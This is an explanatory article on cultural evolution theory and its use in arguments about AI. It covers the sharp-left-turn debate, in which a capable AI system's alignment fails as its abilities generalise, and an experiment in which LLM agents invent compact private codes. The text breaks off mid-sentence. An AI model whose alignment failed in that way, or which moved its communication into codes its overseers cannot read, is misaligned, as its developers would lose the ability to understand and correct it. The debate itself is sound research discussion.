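# Cultural evolution theory in arguments about AI, human values and disempowerment

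## Cultural evolution theory and its critics

Cultural evolution is the change over time in what people learn from one another: their skills, beliefs, norms, tools and words. Cultural evolution theorists use methods from population biology to study how common competing versions of an idea or practice are, and how people's habits of learning make some versions spread and others disappear. Writers on AI have used the theory to judge whether the rise of humans is evidence that AI abilities will jump suddenly, to study how AI changes what people learn and pass on, and to argue that culture could stop benefiting people once machines carry it. The theory's models are well developed, but its empirical record is patchier and it has some persistent critics.

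Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, two of the field's founders, define culture narrowly, as information that can affect people's behaviour and that they get from others through teaching, imitation and other kinds of social learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) describes this definition as fairly typical of the field, though nobody has defined precisely what "information" means in it. A cultural variant is any idea, skill, norm or practice that people can learn this way and that exists in competing versions. Cultural transmission is the passing of a variant from one person to another.

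### Three conditions and two early models

Evolution by selection needs variation, transmission and differential success. None of these requires genes, and recipes meet all three conditions. Cooks make the same dish in different ways, learn their methods from other cooks, and keep making and teaching some recipes while dropping the rest. Darwin thought that words compete in this way, with shorter and easier forms replacing the others.

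*Cultural evolution* (Nichols, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2024) traces the field's mathematical origins to a 1973 paper by the geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and the biologist Marcus Feldman, who took their modelling methods from population genetics and epidemiology. In their simplest kind of model, children learn only from their parents. Suppose a fraction p of adults have a cultural variant and couples form at random. A child always learns the variant if both parents have it and never does if neither has it. If only the mother has it, the child learns it with probability m, and if only the father has it, with probability f. The fraction of people with the variant then changes by (m + f − 1) × p(1 − p) each generation.

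So the variant spreads whenever m + f is greater than 1, whether or not it benefits its carriers. A gene that each parent has an even chance of passing on has m = f = ½, so its frequency stays the same unless carriers leave more children. A cultural variant can spread without this advantage, which is the main reason for modelling culture separately. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman also distinguished this "vertical" learning from "oblique" learning (from other adults) and "horizontal" learning (from peers), both of which can spread a variant much faster.

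Boyd and Richerson's *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) focuses on learners, who don't copy at random. A transmission bias is any tendency that affects what they copy. Some biases depend on the variant itself, as when people copy a tool because it visibly works better. Others depend on the person being copied: success bias favours people who do well at the task in question, and prestige bias favours people whom others respect. Copying a successful person makes sense because it is easier to spot one than to work out what made them successful, but learners also pick up that person's useless habits.

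Learners with a conformist bias adopt the majority's behaviour more often than its share of the population would predict. In Boyd and Richerson's model, if each learner observes three people, a variant's share p changes by D × p(1 − p)(2p − 1) each generation, where D is the strength of the bias. With D at 0.5, a variant that 60% of people hold rises to 62.4% in one generation, and one that 40% hold falls to 37.6%. Conformity therefore makes each group uniform and preserves the differences between groups, which will matter for the argument about group selection.

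The strength of conformist and prestige bias outside the models is less clear. Henrich and Broesch found that villagers in Fiji sought advice in one domain, such as fishing, from people known for success in another, such as growing yams. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites philosophers who find the evidence for both biases weaker than it first looks.

Boyd and Richerson's approach is called dual inheritance theory because it treats humans as inheriting both genes and culture, each of which shapes the evolution of the other. Dairy farming is the standard example of this gene-culture coevolution. In the fairly recent past, people learned from one another to keep animals for milk, and the practice made genes that let adults digest lactose more common where it spread.

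### Know-how that nobody invented

The best-known case for the importance of cultural evolution is *The Secret of Our Success* (2016) by Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard. Henrich argues that humans came to dominate much more through accumulated know-how than through individual intelligence. Marooned European explorers regularly starved in places where foragers had lived well for thousands of years, because they lacked what the locals had learned from their elders, not because they lacked intelligence.

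Cassava, also called manioc, is the book's most famous example. The bitter kind provides plenty of starch but releases hydrogen cyanide unless people process it at length. The bitter taste goes away before the poison does, and symptoms of poisoning appear long after the meal, so a clever individual experimenting alone would probably stop processing it too early. Yet peoples in the Amazon have a long procedure that works. Henrich considers this an example of cumulative culture, meaning culture that builds up over generations until it exceeds what one person could invent alone.

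In *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, Henrich described to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel how people could arrive at such a procedure without understanding it. The early steps are easy, he said, because rinsing improves the taste. After that, households that happen to process the plant more thoroughly are healthier and raise more children, and their neighbours copy many of their habits, including their recipes. When people brought the plant to Africa without the full procedure, Africans ate it badly processed and developed goitre.

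In *Cultural Selection*, the philosopher Tim Lewens argues that Henrich's account of the same case gives too small a role to people's thinking. Tukanoan people in Amazonia wait two days before baking their cassava bread. Lewens says blind imitation can't explain where this step came from, and that the explanation has to include people's own judgement and a widespread taste for fermented food. His correction seems fair, but most of Henrich's point holds, because many people who each understand a little could still produce something that no one of them could have designed.

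Henrich argues that only humans depend so heavily on cumulative culture, despite its usefulness, because it is hard to start. A brain specialised in learning from others uses energy but brings little benefit while the others know nothing worth learning. On his account, our ancestors got past this barrier by luck. The climate fluctuated at a rate that made the previous generation's knowledge useful, their hands were free for tools, and predators on the savanna pushed them into large groups where someone was likely to be doing something worth copying. After that, bigger brains and richer culture each promoted the growth of the other.

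Henrich calls the result a collective brain, a connected population whose size and links determine how much know-how it can keep and improve. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, add that the diversity of its members matters too, because most inventions recombine existing ideas. Their evidence includes US patents from 1880 to 1940. More populous counties produced more patents per person, and people with the same surname patented more when they lived in more diverse counties. More connection can also hurt, because a tightly linked population can settle on a mediocre solution before anyone has developed the alternatives. Henrich and Muthukrishna suggest that this is why electric cars, which made up over a third of American car production in 1900, then vanished for most of a century.

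The weakest part of the case is the comparison with other human species. Neanderthals had larger brains than the people who replaced them, and Henrich suggests to Patel that the newcomers may have been less able individually but won because their groups were better connected. That could be true, but brain size is only a rough guide to ability, and Henrich agrees that nobody knows what gave the expanding population its advantage. The question also matters for arguments about AI, because the AI researcher Quintin Pope uses culture to explain the human takeoff.

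### How a population could lose a skill

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, put the link between population and know-how into a formula. He was trying to explain why Tasmanians had so few tools. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had nearly all of those plus hundreds more. Tasmanians seemed to have lost some of the tools they once had. At Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen by 4,000 years ago, and bone tools later disappeared altogether.

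In the model, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person, and they usually do worse. The most likely result falls short of the original by an amount α. Results also scatter, by an amount β, along a lopsided bell curve (a Gumbel distribution) with a longer tail on the high side, so a few learners surpass their model through luck or a useful mistake. The average skill then changes each generation by

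−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Each term has a simple meaning. In a group of N people with this kind of scatter, the best person stands on average β × ln N above the mean, so choosing that person as the model gains the group that much. Copying costs α. The long upper tail lifts the average result 0.577β above the most likely one. The skill improves if the gains exceed the loss, which happens when N is greater than e raised to the power (α/β − 0.577). The ratio α/β works as a measure of how hard a skill is to learn, and the required population climbs steeply with it:

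| Difficulty (α/β) | Learners needed to keep the skill | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 83 | +3.9β | +2.3β |
| 7 | about 616 | +1.9β | +0.3β |
| 8 | about 1,674 | +0.9β | −0.7β |

Henrich roughly estimated that Tasmania had 800 learners at European contact, counting only adults of one sex and leaving out the old. A group that shrinks to that size keeps improving its easy skills but slowly loses its hardest ones. Henrich argues that this matches Tasmania, where stone tools got somewhat finer while more complex equipment disappeared. He says the cold climate can't explain the loss, because the foragers of Tierra del Fuego lived further south on similar resources and had bows, nets, sewn clothing and an arrow that took 14 steps to make. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in touch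 with larger groups to the north.

### Whether the record fits

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, criticized both the model and its fit to the evidence. They argue that the model's result depends on learners copying the best person. If people copy only their parents, or only the majority, population size has no effect, and field studies of small-scale societies suggest that parents do most of the teaching.

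Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied the same year that the 2004 paper had already covered mostly parental learning. If learners copy the best person a fraction q of the time and their parents otherwise, the whole formula is multiplied by q. This slows change but leaves the threshold the same unless q is zero. Aka foragers in central Africa tell researchers that they learned their skills from their parents, but young Aka men also learn from great elephant hunters and prestigious healers, so q is probably not zero. The algebra seems decisive against the claim that mostly parental learning breaks the model.

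The critics have a stronger case on Tasmania. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only artefact that Tasmanians definitely stopped making, and these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians kept making harder things, including woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters. If that's right, Tasmanians lost an easy skill and kept difficult ones, the reverse of what the model predicts. Henrich and colleagues left Tasmania for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on one case.

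Vaesen and colleagues counted eight statistical comparisons between societies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, and only two found the predicted link. One covered 10 fisher-farmer groups in Oceania. The other, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits across 40 farming and herding groups. Among hunter-gatherers, the better predictor is usually environmental risk, such as the chance that food runs out, as *Expanding the causal menu* also reports.

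Henrich and colleagues object that these tests use the wrong population size. In the model, N is the number of people who can learn from one another, which may be far larger than a census count of one group because hunter-gatherer bands often have wide contacts. The objection is reasonable, but it also means that until somebody measures N properly, the tests provide little evidence for or against the theory, whether they fail or succeed.

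Laboratory experiments avoid that problem because the experimenter sets the group size. In several of them, larger groups developed better skills and artefacts. In one, groups saw demonstrations of a simple tool and a more rewarding complex one, and small groups were much more likely to lose the complex one permanently. Nichols and colleagues repeat a serious caveat, which is that few such experiments check whether a person working alone for the same total time would have got just as far. Without that check, an experiment may show only that groups learn faster, whereas the theory claims that they achieve things no individual could. Population size can also affect complexity in more than one way. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models separate groups that build up their own inventions and then combine them when people migrate, a process that doesn't require any loss in copying. The mechanism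 seems real, but how much of prehistory it explains is still an open question.

### Why this is not a theory of memes

Writers on AI often treat dual inheritance theory and memetics as one thing. Memetics comes from Richard Dawkins, who proposed in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that culture consists of units called memes, such as tunes, catchphrases or ways of making pots. People copy memes from mind to mind as cells copy genes. A meme that is good at getting copied can spread even if it does nothing for its carrier. Dawkins describes the meme as having an interest of its own.

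Memetics requires faithful copying, because a unit that changes at every step doesn't last long enough for selection to act on it. Dual inheritance models don't require it, and in Henrich's 2004 model skills accumulate even though the probability of an exact copy is zero. Henrich and Boyd had shown in 1998 that conformity can substitute for accurate copying. Individual learners make many mistakes, but if they tend to adopt the most common version, the population as a whole stays much the same from one generation to the next.

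Dual inheritance models also do not attribute interests to cultural variants. The actors in these models are people, whose learning habits exist because they benefited our ancestors on average. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the history of science can be described either as a struggle between selfish hypotheses or as scientists choosing theories for their predictive power. Both descriptions fit the same events, and the first sounds as though the scientists have lost control only because of its metaphor.

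Dual inheritance theory can also explain how culture harms the people who carry it, without the stronger and more disputed assumptions of memetics. The condition m + f > 1 can hold whether or not a variant is good for anyone, and learners who copy prestigious people copy their bad habits as well. On either theory, ideas have so far needed human hosts.

Memetics has other problems. A child in a religious town may come to believe in God through dozens of people at once, so the belief has no single source and nothing like Mendel's laws applies. Daniel Dennett, the philosopher who defended memes longest, loosened the definition so that ideas only had to resemble each other closely to count as the same meme, but this gave up most of what made the theory distinctive.

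### Copying or reconstruction

Dan Sperber, a French anthropologist and cognitive scientist, thinks the field overrates copying. Suppose you eat a slice of a friend's sponge cake and later bake one much like it. You probably reconstructed the cake from what you already knew about baking such cakes, rather than working out the recipe from the taste. Sperber argues that most cultural transmission works this way. He calls the forms on which people's reconstructions converge "attractors". Shared psychology, local tradition, or a practical problem with only a few good solutions can create one. On this view, a practice may be stable because people keep arriving at it independently, with little faithful imitation.

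Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, sharpened the point with the Price equation, a piece of bookkeeping that splits any evolutionary change into two parts:

average change × average fitness = cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is the trait and w is a person's cultural fitness, meaning how many learners that person influences. The covariance measures selection, or whether people with more of the trait attract more learners. The other term measures transformation, the average difference between what people produce and what they learned from. Transformation is usually close to zero in genetics, so steady change towards good design points to selection there, but it can be large in culture.

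Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each learner taking songs from five people in the previous generation. In every version, songs became simpler and easier to sing. In the first, learners preferred singers with simple songs. In the second, they chose teachers at random but forgot unusual details and replaced them with more predictable ones. In the third, they preferred virtuosos with complicated songs, so selection favoured complexity, but forgetting had a stronger effect. The three curves look almost identical, so someone who sees only the trend can't tell whether selection favoured simple songs, favoured complicated ones or was absent. Nettle concludes that culture is a system of inheritance only metaphorically, or as an idealization.

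Dual inheritance theorists have decent replies. Henrich built the 2004 model on the Price equation too, and its −α is a transformation term. Henrich and Boyd also argued in 2002 that strong attractors can make copying models work better. If every learner ends up at one of a few stable forms, those forms behave much like discrete units, and selective copying then determines which becomes common. Lewens proposes reconciling the two views in a similar way, by analogy with biology, where the way organisms develop makes some variations more likely than others and selection acts on the variations that result.

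There is still disagreement about where good design comes from. In Henrich's model, transformation does damage and selective copying repairs it. In Nettle's second run, transformation produces all of the improvement. Which is closer to the truth probably depends on the subject. Songs and stories have to suit human memory, so reconstructing them from memory will tend to improve them, but it won't tend to produce a correct method for removing cyanide.

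### Selection between groups

The most contested part of the theory is its account of cooperation. Darwin noted that a tribe with many brave and loyal members would beat its rivals, even though bravery tends to harm the individual. Biologists have long doubted that competition between tribes could spread such traits through genes alone, because selfish members out-reproduce the others and intermarriage reduces the differences between tribes. Culture may avoid this problem, because groups can stay different despite constant migration if newcomers adopt the local norms and people punish those who break them.

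Richerson and Boyd build their account of human sociality on this. In their account, tribes of roughly 500 to 1,500 people competed, and the better-organised ones spread their norms of cooperation and punishment. Life under these norms then favoured genes for a psychology suited to following them.

Critics doubt that the social instincts in question are innate, and they object that the term "cultural group selection" covers too much. A herd of fast deer will outgrow a herd of slow deer because each fast deer escapes predators more often, which can be explained without selection between herds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this objection to the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, in whose version a group flourishes because its members share a better way of thinking. Group selection is needed to explain a norm only when the norm disadvantages the individual and helps the group. Even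 then, "selection" may mean that one group destroyed another or that it copied a neighbour's ways, and these are very different processes for the people involved. Henrich tells Patel that both happened often.

The evidence for particular cases is also mixed. According to one prominent hypothesis, belief in punishing gods spread because it made large groups cooperate. Nichols and colleagues report that experiments across cultures support a link between such beliefs and cooperation. But several studies failed to replicate the finding that religious reminders make people more generous. Researchers have also defined these "high gods" inconsistently, and one definition, gods who care about cooperative behaviour, makes the hypothesis nearly circular.

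## Whether the rise of humans predicts a sudden jump in AI abilities

Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first animal brains to human ones. Humans then went from the first farms to Moon landings in about 12,000 years, with much the same brains. Some writers expect AI training to follow the same pattern. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers in small steps that improve its results, roughly as selection adjusts genes. By analogy, training could one day produce a model that learns and invents much faster than training can improve it.

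In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares called the predicted event a "sharp left turn". AI systems would start to work well in domains far from their training, and whatever had kept them aligned with their developers' wishes would stop doing so. Human history looks like a precedent for both changes. People's abilities spread quickly into new domains, and people then invented contraceptives, even though natural selection had shaped their ancestors to leave descendants.

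### The dispute in 2008

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky were already arguing about the analogy between the rise of humans and AI in 2008. In *Surprised by Brains* (Yudkowsky, 2008), two observers who have seen evolution but never an intelligent species discuss the first humans. One predicts that brains with language will design complex machines about a thousand times faster than evolution could. The other objects that chimpanzees share 95% of human genes, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas. The first observer suggests several reasons why they aren't, including a threshold in how minds work and childhood learning that builds on itself, but has no firm answer. Yudkowsky accepted that the parallel proved nothing about AI, and used it to show how absurd a real change can seem in advance.

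People often say that Hanson credits shared culture for the rise of humans and Yudkowsky credits better brains. That is roughly right, but it simplifies what they wrote at the time. The believer character in Yudkowsky's writing credits brains and language together, and expects ideas to accumulate while brains stay the same. In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (Hanson, 2008), Hanson said he knew too little about the first humans to comment on them. He objected that the arrival of humans, farming and industry each seemed to raise growth rates by a similar amount, whereas Yudkowsky's theory implied that the first should stand out. Hanson stated the cultural explanation plainly in *Debating Yudkowsky*, written after a live debate in 2011, where he said that accumulating insights through culture was the key human advantage. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks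 several modest brain improvements made culture and language possible, and evidence of an important architectural difference between human and other primate brains would influence him.

The disagreement matters because it affects how far one AI project could get ahead of the rest. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Hanson noted that chimpanzees had no way to acquire a useful change in human brains, while human inventions spread to rivals who imitate them. If AI progress is like culture, the leader's advantage shrinks as rivals copy its advances. Yudkowsky replied that the important improvements would be to the AI's equivalent of a brain, and that a human can't install a ready-made better cortex.

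### Pope's argument

Quintin Pope accepts the cultural explanation and uses it to reject the analogy altogether. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. The argument has five steps:

1. Before culture, an animal's death erased what it had learned, so only genes carried improvements to the next generation.
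2. Brains learn much faster than genes change.
3. Culture let humans keep some of each generation's learning, so progress stopped depending on the speed of genetic change.
4. AI training has no comparable store of learning that it keeps throwing away.
5. The rise of humans is therefore no evidence that AI will take a sharp left turn.

On this account, our ancestors' individual abilities rose smoothly as their brains grew, and the sudden jump came when their learning began to accumulate instead of being lost.

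Pope supports the second and third steps with a rough calculation. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365.25 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

in the time that selection makes one. If only one part in 10,000 of this learning enters the culture, that is still about 126,000 updates for each genetic one, which Pope gives as roughly 100,000.

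The calculation gives a brain update and a generation of selection equal weight. The two are hardly comparable, since a brain update might slightly improve a spear throw, while a generation of selection reflects which members of a whole population survived and had children. Pope thinks the brain update is probably worth more, but doesn't measure it. Even if it were worth only a thousandth as much as a generation of selection, culture would still be 126 times as fast.

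A bigger problem is that the same arithmetic predicts takeoffs that never happened. A species with 20-year generations that passed on only one part in ten million of its learning should also improve 126 times as fast as genetic evolution allows. Chimpanzees learn from one another too, but they had no such takeoff. So the amount of learning passed on can't fully explain the rise of humans.

### What culture added

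Even before human culture, some of what animals learned survived their deaths. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams. In parts of the monkey cortex, about a tenth of the neurons fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. Researchers dispute whether these "mirror neurons" exist for imitation, but they suggest that brains could learn a lot from watching others long before human culture. If passing on more learning was such an easy gain, it is strange that it took so long to evolve.

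One reply is that animals already pass on about as much as they can through social learning. A young chimpanzee may learn to crack nuts as well as its mother, but the next generation starts from the same place. On this view, animal traditions give every generation the same head start, while human culture gives each generation a bigger one than the last. This reply rescues the argument and fits Henrich's account of why cumulative culture is hard to start. It also changes the argument's first step, because the important difference is now between learning that accumulates and learning that doesn't. Why only humans developed learning that accumulates is still unexplained.

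Henrich's cassava case is a further difficulty for Pope's calculation, in which culture saves a fraction of what individual brains have learned. On Henrich's account, no individual ever discovered the cassava procedure. If much of culture works this way, then besides saving what people learned, it was a second evolutionary search that ran across many brains and outlasted all of them.

The human jump looks more like a real discontinuity if a population already had plenty of capacity to learn from others and lacked only a particular invention, perhaps symbolic language, that made the capacity useful. Telephone wires similarly carried voices for decades before modems let them carry data, and nobody could have predicted when the modem would arrive by measuring the wires. Nobody knows whether human prehistory went this way, but Pope's conclusion depends on understanding the mechanism, and we don't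 understand it well enough to rule this out.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a related criticism in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). Byrnes divides cultural progress into producing and transmitting ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on those without limit. Pope's argument covers transmission, where AI models already resemble humans because they learn from enormous amounts of human text, but it leaves out the other two. Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper, who come out knowing more mathematics without any new data from outside. They can do this because they can judge which ideas make sense, and their judgment improves as they work.

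Byrnes thought that publicly available models in January 2025 had no significant ability to do all three. They could notice a mistake within a conversation, but couldn't permanently correct what they knew, as a person can or as a textbook's publisher can in a new edition. Byrnes's remark that AI had not yet proved a long-standing conjecture on its own is now out of date, because AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Those results weaken any claim that models can't go beyond human knowledge. They are weaker evidence about fields such as law or military strategy, because software can check a formal mathematical proof with certainty, and Byrnes's point was about judgement where no such checker exists.

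### Whether AI training wastes as much

The claim that AI has no similar bottleneck rests on how developers use computing power. Evolution selected among slightly different brain designs. Each brain learned for a lifetime, and its learning was then lost. An AI developer working this way would train millions of tiny models and delete them. Developers instead put most of their computing power into one large model, because that produces better results. Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much computing power on all its tuning of GPT-4 as on the final training run. Researchers also tried a two-level method called Model Agnostic Meta Learning, with 10 to 40 times as much computation in the inner loop as in the outer one. Later work got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop.

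New models do usually start from scratch, but reusing the work done on earlier ones would add relatively little, because each leading model uses several times as much computing power as the one before. If the factor is ten, all the earlier models together used about 11% as much as the newest, so perfect reuse would add only that much. If the factor is two, it would at most double the total. Both gains are far smaller than the 100,000 times or more that Pope attributes to human culture.

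This is a good argument about training runs, but it leaves out what models learn in use. In 2023, a person could explain something new to GPT-4 and find that it was lost in the next conversation, much as what an animal without culture learns is lost when it dies. Developers can recover some of this knowledge by training later models on earlier conversations and completed tasks, though nobody has shown how much this helps. Pope's comparison therefore rules out one large source of waste but doesn't show that there are no others.

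### Whether a known cause makes the case irrelevant

Pope goes further and says that if we understand what caused the sudden rise of humans, and that cause doesn't apply to AI, then nobody should cite evolution when forecasting AI progress. Suppose a carmaker's cars explode because it fitted them with landmines as hubcaps. Its record wouldn't help predict whether other companies' cars will explode.

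The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). He objects that this standard would eliminate most historical comparisons, since two cases always differ in some of their causes. If the landmine company had dominated the car market, he argues, that would be some evidence about how far to trust carmakers. He also imagines a history in which civilization developed steadily over millions of years and people mostly tried to have as many descendants as possible. Anyone who learned that this had happened would expect a smoother future for AI, so he concludes that the actual history must be some evidence for a less smooth one.

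Pope's answer in the comments uses conditional probabilities. Suppose there is a general tendency for optimization processes to produce sharp left turns. The human jump supports that idea only if the jump would have been less likely without the tendency:

odds after = odds before × P(jump | tendency) ÷ P(jump | no tendency)

Pope sets both probabilities close to 1 because he thinks any species that suddenly gained access to so much wasted learning would have made a similar jump. On his view, the odds therefore don't change. He regards Mowshowitz's alternative history as practically impossible. Mowshowitz concedes that if the jump was that inevitable, people should stop citing it and discuss the mechanisms that made it so.

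The formula is right, and the dispute is about its last term. Suppose someone initially gives the general tendency a 20% chance of being real, and is sure that it would have produced the human jump. If the jump was certain even without the tendency, the estimate stays at 20%. If the jump had a 90% chance without it, the estimate rises to 22%, and if it had a 50% chance, to 33%. The human case becomes strong evidence only if that chance was around 10%, which raises the estimate to 71%. Given how little agreement there is about why culture took off, certainty seems too high and 10% seems too low. On those estimates, the rise of humans is weak evidence for a sharp left turn, though still stronger than Pope allows and much weaker than the analogy's supporters need.

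### The alignment half of the analogy

A sharp left turn also requires alignment to fail, and the precedent offered for this is that people stopped behaving as selection had shaped their ancestors to behave. Pope thinks this misdescribes what happened, because each person learns afresh from birth. Ancient and modern people are therefore more like two models trained on different data than one model trained in the Stone Age and deployed in modern cities, so it is unsurprising that they act differently. Mowshowitz is not reassured, because if behaviour depends so heavily on the details of each training run, every new and more capable model is another chance to get those details wrong.

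Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training and proposes a different analogy. In it, a designer called Ev builds humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to leave many descendants. Ev gives them an aversion to injury and a taste for sugar, tests them in the Africa of that time, and leaves. When Ev returns in 2025, humans have invented ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. Ev chose their drives carefully but could not have predicted what humans would do once they had transformed their surroundings.

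Other writers, including Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, think such a designer should be fairly pleased, because humans are numerous and still want children. Byrnes replies that Ev is fictional and could have had any of several goals, but would be surprised in every case. A more serious weakness of the story, which Byrnes also recognizes, is that Ev left for 100,000 years, whereas AI developers can watch their systems, test them and intervene. So the comparison applies best to AI that works for long periods without close supervision, and developers can choose how much supervision to provide.

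### Takeoff by other routes

Rejecting the analogy doesn't rule out very fast progress. Pope says it could happen if AI does AI research, with progress accelerating sharply around the time its contributions exceed those of humans, or if AI seeks out new data that teaches it useful skills. Pope expects both routes to be less abrupt than the human case and easier to study in advance, and doubts that either would break existing alignment methods. In support of the last point, Pope compares eight alignment techniques with eleven recent advances in capabilities, such as better optimizers and more efficient training, and doesn't expect any of the 88 pairs to interfere catastrophically.

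Mowshowitz struggles to see how these routes differ from human culture, since AI that improves the training of later AI resembles people who improve the teaching of their children. He would consider a move to vastly superhuman AI within a few years sharp enough, given that farming civilization lasted millennia and industrial civilization centuries. He also points out that if alignment techniques survive today's advances, that is little evidence that they will work on much more capable systems, where the failure is predicted to occur. Pope replied that a fast takeoff is a sharp left turn only if alignment fails at the same time. This is a fair clarification of the term, but it doesn't resolve much of Mowshowitz's concern.

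By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research, so the first of Pope's two routes is no longer hypothetical. Human history offers little guidance on how that route will go because, as Pope notes, people never redesigned their own brains while culture was transforming their lives.

### Whether AI could have a culture of its own

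If culture caused the human takeoff, AI systems that build on one another's discoveries might repeat it more closely than training does. They would first need to be able to learn from others. In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind used simulated worlds to train agents that could imitate a human in real time in situations new to them, without using recorded human data. This was cultural transmission, as the team said, but copying a demonstration is only the first of Byrnes's three ingredients.

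In *GLOSSOGEN*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) went further by having LLM agents invent something and pass it on. Two agents had to treat a fictional cube-shaped alien. One could see its symptoms and act on it, while the other had the list of treatments, which changed every round. Each character they sent took a second. With 2,000 seconds per round, agents running on GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in English and succeeded 92% of the time. With 150 seconds, English was too slow, and some pairs invented codes. In one code, "@L12gA" meant a gentle 12-second tone at all six faces of the alien, starting from the left.

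Pairs of agents agreed on these codes only when they could talk between rounds with no limit on length, and even then they failed in most rounds. Agents could often produce and understand combinations they had never used before, so the codes were more than lists of abbreviations. Two weaker models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, never developed a code.

The researchers then replaced the agent treating the alien with a newcomer. The newcomer could see up to ten earlier rounds of messages and actions, but not the discussions in which the original pair had agreed what the codes meant. Newcomers did better the more rounds they saw, and some asked their partners about unfamiliar symbols. The effect of the change varied a lot between languages. One GPT 5.4 pair's success rate rose from 85% to 97% with the newcomer, while one Opus 4.7 pair's fell from 94% to 55%. Llama couldn't invent its own languages,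 but it could partly learn ones that Sonnet had invented.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that current LLMs have the ingredients for cumulative cultural evolution. Their experiment shows invention, variation and transmission, including to agents that couldn't have made the invention, but it doesn't show accumulation. Each run had only one replacement, and the original pair had done the inventing, so there was no chain of newcomers each improving on what they inherited. A convincing test would run such a chain for many generations and compare the result with that of a single pair given the same total time. Human experiments on cumulative culture also tend to lack this comparison.

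Henrich thinks AI could greatly expand the collective brain, though he has no strong view on how far this will go. In the interview, Patel suggested that AI systems would have enormous advantages as cultural learners because they can copy everything they know and run in huge numbers. Henrich's main worry was that the copying might be too exact. Many human inventions began with copying mistakes or chance meetings, and a practice copied perfectly may stop working when conditions change. He also wondered where a uniform population of AIs would get the shocks that push human societies to try something new. GLOSSOGEN provides a little evidence against such uniformity, since separate pairs of agents running on the same model invented different languages.

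## How AI changes what people copy and pass on

People already learn words, game strategies and opinions from machines. In *Machine culture* (2023), Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, including Henrich, proposed the term "machine culture" for culture that machines generate, transmit or select. They argue that AI now affects variation, transmission and selection all at once.

AI can create, transmit and select cultural variants. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. It added a new variant to a very old game by playing a move that it estimated a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. Chatbots transmit variants, such as when ChatGPT explains to a student something it learned from human writing. Recommender systems select among variants by deciding what people see and whom they meet. On X, the "who to follow" suggestions mostly benefited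 users who were already the most popular.

### Whether models are more like print or more like people

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that large models are like print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered, and that it is a mistake to treat the models as intelligent agents. A market price compresses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number. A language model similarly compresses text, so a person who asks a chatbot for a cover letter indirectly draws on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants.

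The two views disagree most about where new variants come from. If models only reorganize what people have recorded, they should work best on common cases and worst on new ones. Their effects should also depend heavily on who owns them and on the institutions people build around them, as editors and libel law developed around print. If machines also create new variants, people could learn skills from them that no human had, and might keep those skills after the machines were gone.

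There are reasons to doubt the comparison with print. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that earlier technologies mainly helped people store and find information, whereas a chatbot can also do the reasoning and write the justification. The claim that models are not agents has also become harder to defend. In March 2025, Farrell and colleagues accepted that agent-like AI might arrive one day, but thought it was very far off and that scaling up existing designs wouldn't produce it. AI's more recent work in programming and mathematics is hard to describe as just retrieving existing information.

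James Evans, one of the four authors, has since moved partly towards the other view. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) still call AI a cultural and social technology, but they also describe the model as "a new actor" that is rewriting culture. Much of the original argument still holds. Print transformed societies without having any goals, and a company that owns a popular model can influence what people read whether or not the model is an agent.

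### A strategy that outlasted the machines

In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn something from machines that they would rarely find alone, and then pass it on. They recruited 1,155 people to play a puzzle in which people do worse if they avoid early losses, as they commonly do.

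Players made ten moves through a network of 12 points, gaining or losing points with each move. They could see only the links leading out of places they had already visited. Someone who always took the largest immediate gain could earn at most 10 × 200 = 2,000 points. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 in order to reach links worth 400 each, for a maximum of

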